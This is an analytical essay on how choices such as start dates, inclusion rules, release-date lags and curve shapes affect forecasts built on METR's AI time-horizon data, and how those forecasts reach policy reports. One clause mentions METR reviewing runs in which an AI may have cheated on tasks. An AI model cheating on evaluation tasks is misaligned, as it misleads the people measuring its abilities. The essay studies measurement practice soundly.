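METR also does not test every leading AI model. On its chart page, it warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time-horizon estimate. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

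Failing to measure an AI model can also change which models count as records. Suppose the best AI model in January has an 8-hour horizon, but METR skips it and then measures a rival at 6 hours in April. The trend line then includes the rival as a record, three months later and a quarter lower than the true one. Gaps like this make growth look slower if they fall near the end of the window and faster if they fall near the start.

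METR's limit on reliable measurements also determines which AI models are included. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents affect the software business, fits trends to METR's data starting in 2019 and in 2023. Following METR's rule, it excludes AI models with measured horizons above 16 hours. This is reasonable because METR calls those measurements unreliable, but near the limit it removes overestimates and keeps underestimates. If two AI models both have true horizons of 15 hours, and METR measures one at 12 hours and the other at 19, the fit includes only the first. The rule therefore tends to flatten the most recent part of the trend.

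*The Customer Is the Builder* estimates its uncertainty by resampling AI models 10,000 times, and says that its bands do not cover uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. METR's usual interval covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of AI models. For its one-month forecast, METR tried resampling both, and found that tasks and repeated runs contributed most of the uncertainty. Resampling cannot account for AI models that METR never tested.

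### What a release date hides

METR plots each AI model at the date when its developer first announced it publicly. That date can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November, and METR's definition points to the February date. On TH1.1, time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to four minutes for the original GPT-4, which is 6.9 doublings. That is one doubling every 7.1 months counting from GPT-2's announcement, or every 5.8 months counting from its full release.

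Developers also have AI models for some time before the public learns what those models can do. If every developer waited six months, the trend line would sit six months too late, but its slope would be correct. A delay that changes over time makes the slope wrong. Suppose developers waited two months in 2023 and eight months three years later. Models released over 36 months would then have reached their abilities over only 30, so a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 109.

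For its first paper, METR replaced release dates with estimated training dates and reports that its results stayed largely the same. That check covers AI models up to early 2025, so it cannot rule out that delays between training and release have grown since. METR publishes an AI model's horizon only once the model is public, and Kinniment and colleagues' update also covers only public models. If developers now wait longer to release their best systems, the chart understates how fast AI is improving inside the companies.

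Testing AI models long after their release can introduce the opposite error, making the trend too shallow by overstating early horizons. METR ran the original GPT-4 with agent software it used in later evaluations, so the horizon plotted at March 2023 may be longer than anyone could have achieved with the tools available that month.

### How one start date entered a later study

In a paper published in October 2026, Tadepalli examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating through AI's own research, with no growth in compute or human staff. In the paper's mathematical model, this requires fast enough improvement in both the amount of research that a unit of compute can do (efficiency) and the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability). Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's horizons.

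The paper reports both TH1.1 doubling times and uses the faster one, 131 days, on the grounds that the period since 2023 better matches the time in which people have applied frontier AI to research. The paper's data on research staff also begin in late 2022, so the two inputs cover roughly the same period. This is a reason to consider that period relevant, but it is not evidence that its pace will last.

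The capability condition holds if a certain ratio exceeds 1. That ratio is proportional to the growth rate of horizons:

$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_h$ is the yearly growth rate of horizons and $g_R$ that of research staff, both in natural logarithms. The software share $s$ is the part of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms rather than more compute. $k$ describes how task lengths are distributed, and $\sigma$ describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. A doubling time of 131 days gives $g_h = 1.93$ and a ratio of 3.45. With 196 days, $g_h$ would be 1.29 and the ratio about 2.3, still well above 1.

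The start date matters more in the paper's simulations, which draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. The capability condition holds in 85% of the draws, and both conditions hold in 49%. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that starting in 2019 would lower these shares to about two-thirds and 40%.

Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis attributes almost none of the uncertainty to horizon growth, but it could not detect the effect of choosing a different period. Its simulations draw the growth rate from a distribution based on the 131-day estimate for the period since 2023 and that estimate's interval, so they almost never use a doubling time as long as 196 days.

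### Four curves with the same past

The start date matters less if the analyst lets the growth rate change over time, but then the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Jonas Moss compared four shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The item response model he used, described in the last section, also estimates the trend in ability over time.

In the first version, ability rises along a straight line, so horizons grow exponentially. The second is a quadratic curve, in which growth keeps accelerating. The third is a power law, which can speed up or slow down depending on the data, and here it sped up. The fourth is an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally close to the observed rates.

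The forecasts diverge, especially for longer horizons. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss links the 125-year horizon to the AI Futures forecasts of automated coding. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon.

| Shape of the trend | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
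| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month time horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting the curve left that date at Moss's starting assumption, so the data contain no information about it.

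Moss's choice of data file also set a start date, because the TH1.1 file left out the oldest AI models. The straight line fitted to this file gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), the same as the TH1.1 figure for the period since 2023. A METR researcher pointed out that older results were available and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well.

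When Moss added the older AI models, the scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The longer record had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fit well. Moss considered a line with a breakpoint around the release of o1 but did not fit one. METR's data are therefore not enough to choose among these four shapes, and it remains unknown whether a bent line would do better than all of them.

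### Why a tenfold error moves the date by about a year

Moss's other main claim, described in the last section, is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A sizable share of the tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. These hard tasks lower an AI model's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, because success on an easy task cannot exceed 100%. For the newest AI model in Moss's data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes.

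METR's researchers dispute the correction, but even if Moss is right, it has a limited effect on forecasts because it doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at 4.3 months per doubling, the correction would shift forecasts by about 14 months.

Moss says that the correction changes forecasts by no more than about a year, which is roughly true for the two accelerating curves. Replacing a task of typical difficulty with a randomly chosen one moves the date for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2028 to January 2029 on the quadratic, and from April 2028 to June 2029 on the power law. But on the straight line, the date moves 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

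The delay is longer on the straight line because doublings do not get faster on it and because the gap between Moss's two definitions is more than tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two values are 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, which differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is a delay of 20 months.

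## What forecasters should report before a trend informs policy

A trend usually reaches policymakers as a date, such as the year in which AI could do a month of software work. For steady exponential growth, the date depends on the starting level $h_0$, the target $h_1$ and the doubling time $T$:

$$\text{time to target} = T\,\log_2\frac{h_1}{h_0}$$

The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public AI model in November 2026 was 27 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 2.6 more doublings. The table shows how many months that would take at three of METR's doubling times, and how the result changes if the true starting horizon is half as long or the target is a working year of 2,000 hours.

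| Doubling time | 27 to 167 hours | 13.5 to 167 hours | 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (TH2) | 9.5 | 13 | 22 |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| 196 days (TH1.1, since 2019) | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The forecast therefore reaches the one-month horizon in September 2027 at the fastest rate and in April 2028 at the slowest. Halving the starting level adds one doubling, which delays the date by 3.6 to 6.4 months. An error in the starting level can matter almost as much as the choice of doubling time for a target this close, though the choice of doubling time matters much more for the working-year horizon.

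In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa wrote that the most important results of METR's first paper were the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date it implied for a one-month (167-hour) horizon, 2030. Starting from the horizon METR measured in November 2026, even that slow doubling time gives a date about two years earlier. A line that doubles every 6.5 months and reaches 167 hours in 2030 would be at three hours or less in November 2026, about a ninth of the measured horizon. Forecasters who update the slope but keep an old starting point, or update the starting point but keep an old slope, will get a date that neither dataset supports.

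### When the shape matters more than the data

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One parameter in the group's model describes how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it.

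A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$3.6 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\ \text{months}$$

| Each doubling takes | Months to 167 hours | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 | 27 |
| The same time | 9.5 | 47 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 | 90 |

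The three versions reach a one-month horizon within seven weeks of each other, too close for noisy measurements to distinguish. They reach 125 working years, the distant target in Moss's forecasts, more than five years apart. In the first version, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. A forecaster with a distant target should therefore report results for several trend shapes, since better data on today's AI models will not settle which one is right.

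The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that disagreement about the shape can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The team added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

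The inputs for uplift are also uncertain. In the simple version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give May 2028. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible present uplift. Starting from 1.04 would delay the result by almost two years, to spring 2030.

In August 2026, the three forecasters' median dates with the full mathematical model were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Forecasters should report that assumption with the dates, because a policymaker may be deciding whether to slow developers down.

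### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leading AI model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, then raised the median because growth might have sped up.

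METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart five weeks later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The slower trend would not have reached that level until about August. By March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if METR could measure it at all.

Extending the trends from Opus 4.5's five hours is a fair test because it uses only what forecasters knew in January. By late November, a 196-day doubling time predicts 18 hours and a 131-day doubling time predicts 35. METR's estimate of 27 hours is between the two and close to Cotra's January median. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take almost two more doublings in six weeks.

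The slow trend underestimated progress, but Cotra's March revision seems to have overestimated it. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every three and a half months, which was close to the recent pace. The starting level was probably too high. After METR's noise correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, and the same growth from that level gives only 64 hours in December.

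Cotra's January forecast did not specify which task suite would decide the result, and METR replaced its suite in November. If the new tasks are harder for their length, so that the same AI model would have scored 1.5 times as high on the old ones, the reading would be 40 hours, at Cotra's 80th percentile instead of near the median. Forecasters should specify the task suite, the success rate and the set of AI models that will decide the result, and state what happens if the suite changes.

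### Rules, versions and labels

Forecasters depend on dataset compilers to state their inclusion rules, keep old versions of the data available, and label estimated values, because forecasters cannot easily do these things afterwards.

A compiler who writes the inclusion rule before seeing the results cannot select AI models to fit the expected trend. Epoch AI's top-10 rule for training compute comes close to preventing such selection, since it leaves little to judgement once the compute estimates exist. METR publishes its estimate for an AI model once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate, but for practical reasons it has a looser approach to choosing which models to test. According to METR's chart page, a test typically takes at least one to two weeks and involves about a thousand runs, repairs to broken tasks, and human review of runs in which the AI may have cheated.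 A fixed rule that required testing every leading AI model would therefore create a lot of work. Listing the omitted models takes almost no effort, and METR does this for some recent releases.

Fixed rules also become outdated. A citation threshold that suited 2022 may let in too many papers by 2026. Compilers should be free to change a rule, provided that they publish the trend under both the old and new versions.

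METR's chart page is a good example of versioning. It provides separate results for TH1 and TH1.1, links to the analysis code and raw data, and lists changes by date, including the correction of 3 March 2026. Anyone whose February forecast no longer matches the chart can find out why. Epoch AI's changelog, by contrast, doesn't mention the increase in the citation threshold for notable AI models. Most of METR's tasks are private, so outsiders can repeat its calculations but not most of its measurements.

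Confidential data make checking even harder. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI models about twice as fast as before rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Days after METR published the estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

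They combined METR's central estimate with its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 when applied to the full range that would not surprise METR, 1.3 to 3. Forecasters who rely on an estimate like this should report the range of dates it implies and identify the inputs that outsiders cannot check.

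When a dataset labels its estimated values, an analyst can repeat a calculation without those values. Epoch AI and METR both label theirs. Results without the estimates are not necessarily better, since the remaining AI models or tasks may not be typical, but publishing both versions shows how far the conclusion depends on the estimates. Replacing the estimates with measurements would cost much more than publishing both versions.

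### Checks on the trend line

Forecasters should report doubling times for several start dates, because the choice of window can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The extra fits take minutes. Tadepalli, for example, reported METR's trends from both 2019 and 2023, so readers could check the paper's conclusion against the slower trend.

Leave-one-out tests, which refit the trend with one AI model omitted at a time, take just as little effort. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one on its time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. Using data from before Claude Mythos Preview, it found a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it omitted. The institute acknowledges that it has few models to fit, but the test suggests that no single model creates the trend. Over two years, however, a doubling time of 4.1 months would produce 58-fold growth,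 about twice the 28-fold growth that 5.0 months would produce.

When the compiler of a dataset changes its tasks, running the same AI models on the old and new tasks separates real progress from the effect of the change. METR did this for TH1.1. This comparison becomes harder over time because developers withdraw old AI models, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

The AI Futures Project's spring forecasts show what happens when several changes arrive together. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

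- They switched from TH1 to TH1.1.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

The list is unusually open, but only the first item is purely a change of dataset, and the post gives one combined shift for each forecaster. The last change brings the target 1.6 doublings closer, which accounts for about six months of Kokotajlo's shift, assuming steady growth at four months per doubling. Rerunning the forecast after each change would have shown how much of each shift came from new evidence about AI and how much from a new task suite or a revised opinion.

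### Changing many choices at once

Checks that change one choice at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. Psychologists developed a method for testing such combinations after a series of findings failed to replicate. *Increasing Transparency through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that researchers partly construct their data by deciding what to exclude and how to classify the rest. Each combination of reasonable decisions produces a different dataset, and a multiverse analysis runs the same calculation on all of them.

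Steegen and colleagues demonstrated it on two published studies of whether women's fertility during the menstrual cycle affects their religiosity and politics. The original researchers had made five debatable choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman "dating" one partner counts as single. The first study had 180 possible combinations of choices. After removing inconsistent combinations, Steegen and colleagues had 120 datasets for the first study and 210 for the second.

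The first study had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity, with a *p*-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of the 210 did. The analysis also showed that results depended heavily on how the researchers classified relationships, because one answer on the questionnaire was ambiguous. A clearer question would have cut the number of datasets by two-thirds.

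This analysis is still needed when forecasters fix their rules in advance. As Steegen and colleagues point out, a preregistered study still reports the result of only one combination of choices, so readers cannot see what the others would have given. Announcing an inclusion rule beforehand would keep METR or Epoch AI from choosing it to fit the results, but the rule may still be arbitrary.

A specification curve presents the same kind of information as a multiverse analysis, but it plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. According to *Multiverse analysis*, a glossary entry from the open-research group FORRT, the two methods differ in their displays, and a multiverse analysis typically uses a histogram and a grid of tiles. For a doubling time, the curve would show at a glance whether all the shortest estimates share a start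 date.

METR's March note already includes a small multiverse analysis, which combines four success curves with two sets of tasks (all tasks or only private ones) and corrects each result for noise in the human times. The eight resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. All are well below the published 12 hours, and two fall just below the published 95% interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. When METR changed only the curve, the results stayed well inside that interval. The combined analysis is more informative, though all eight results share the same uncertain noise correction.

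The extrapolation to a one-month horizon is another example. It can be run with the three doubling times and two starting levels from the first table, and with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, the same time or 10% more. These 18 combinations give dates from 9 to 27 months after November 2026, with a median of 14. The doubling time affects the date most, followed by the starting level. Whether doublings speed up or slow down has little effect. The order would be different for the 125-year horizon, where that choice alone changes the waiting time more than threefold.

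The median of 14 months should not count as a forecast, however. It gives the 196-day doubling time the same weight as the two faster ones, although that rate describes recent growth poorly. Without the 196-day rate, the longest wait falls from 27 months to 18 and the median from 14 to 12. An analyst could also shift the median by listing more start dates from one period. The number of combinations that support a conclusion likewise depends on which ones the analyst lists.

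The main objection to multiverse analysis is that weak specifications can obscure strong ones. Steegen and colleagues accept that the choice of options is subjective and that some options are better than others. They say that if one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the alternatives is uninformative. But when all the options seem plausible, they suggest averaging the *p*-values as a first step, which weights the options equally. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a critical reply, proposes that a researcher might instead reject a test that depends so much on arbitrary choices. For time horizons, that would mean not publishing a figure when the task suite cannot support one, as METR nearly did when it warned about readings above 16 hours.

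Short (2026) notes in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. A forecaster can therefore report the full range of estimates first, then a narrower range based on preferred choices, with the reason for each exclusion. Readers who disagree with excluding a particular start date can then put it back. The main drawback is the work of justifying every option.

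### Keeping score

Past forecasts show how wide the ranges should have been. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. A few months later, Cotra's slow trend underestimated progress. Forecasters who looked at only one of these misses would correct for the wrong bias.

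The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In April 2026, it estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it put the figure at 70–90%. Publishing such comparisons is good practice, and the change between these two shows how provisional a score can be. Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, using data from inside companies. The scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times OpenAI's figure in that data and 114 times Google's. The two assessments measure different things, so a fair score requires agreement beforehand on what counts as success.

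Scoring is slow, and two or three forecasts are weak evidence of skill. It is still the only item on this list that tests the forecaster as well as the data. A policymaker who receives a new date should be able to see the same forecaster's previous dates and the reasons for any changes.

### What reaches policy documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably the most important way these datasets reach governments. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. METR's chart is one of the report's key references, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer aimed partly at policymakers.

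The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes the report's trend as a doubling every seven months in the length of certain software engineering tasks that AI can complete. If that rate continues, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. This passage keeps the caveats that the trend covers only some software work and that the forecast depends on the rate continuing. Both the article and the official announcement, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, include the report's warning that AI abilities are "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* includes a broader caveat, that progress towards 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate.

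The newspaper's passage omits the success rate, which makes the forecast hard to interpret. Before the report came out in February 2026, METR had already given Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so at that success rate the several-hour tasks forecast for 2027 had been reached in 2025. The forecast makes sense at an 80% success rate. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which would reach four hours in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

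The report also omits the fitting window. Its seven-month doubling time is for growth since 2019. About a week before the report appeared, METR had released TH1.1, which gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. A report that takes many months to write will lag behind a dataset that changes within weeks. If the report gave the data version and fitting window beside each rate, readers would at least know what to check.

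The executive summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the British government's own measurements, similarly gives a doubling time of eight months for performance in "some areas". The qualifier makes clear that the rate doesn't apply to everything, but the sentence doesn't identify the areas or give a range. The summary also reports that AI models complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That comparison is more concrete, and readers can understand it without knowing how anyone fitted a curve.

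UK AISI's later estimate of a 4.1 to 5.0 month doubling time for cybersecurity shows how quickly a headline figure can become outdated. Doubling every eight months means eightfold growth in two years, compared with at least 28-fold at the later rates. The two figures may cover different areas, so the difference is not necessarily an acceleration. A policy team that copied only the headline number could not tell whether progress had sped up or the estimates covered different areas.

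It would also help if forecasters named the kind of work a trend covers. Kwa notes that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals about 19 to 24 months of progress, so a labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency should not plan around the same date.

### The cost of waiting

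AI keeps improving while forecasters run these checks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a government that waits a year for a better estimate will face AI models with horizons ten times as long. Measurement may also become less precise, because each new suite needs longer and more expensive tasks. METR could not have produced its first trend if it had met every standard above. Kwa says the team did only as much work as a sufficiently robust result required, because it was so expensive to create tasks and time people.

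Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a similar trade in November, publishing their new forecasts quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers for corrections. That seems reasonable when the reasoning is public and the forecasters intend to revise their forecast, but such a forecast would be a poor basis for a law that is hard to change. Overestimating the pace of progress can also do harm, because policymakers may be less willing to act on the next warning if a predicted date passes without the event.

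How precise a forecast a government needs depends on how long its response takes. Suppose it wants rules in force before AI models reach a one-month horizon. At the three doubling times in the first table, that would happen in 9.5 to 17 months. If drafting and enforcement take 18 months, the government is already late in all three cases, so a more precise estimate would not change its decision to start. If they take six months, it has 3.5 to 11 months to spare, and better evidence could change its plans.

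Forecasters can finish most of the checks within even the shorter delay. An analyst who has the data needs only days to vary the start date, drop each AI model in turn and remove the estimated values. Timing people on new tasks takes much longer, but forecasters can publish those results later as a revision. A government can begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as reporting requirements, and set dates for reviewing them against the new data.
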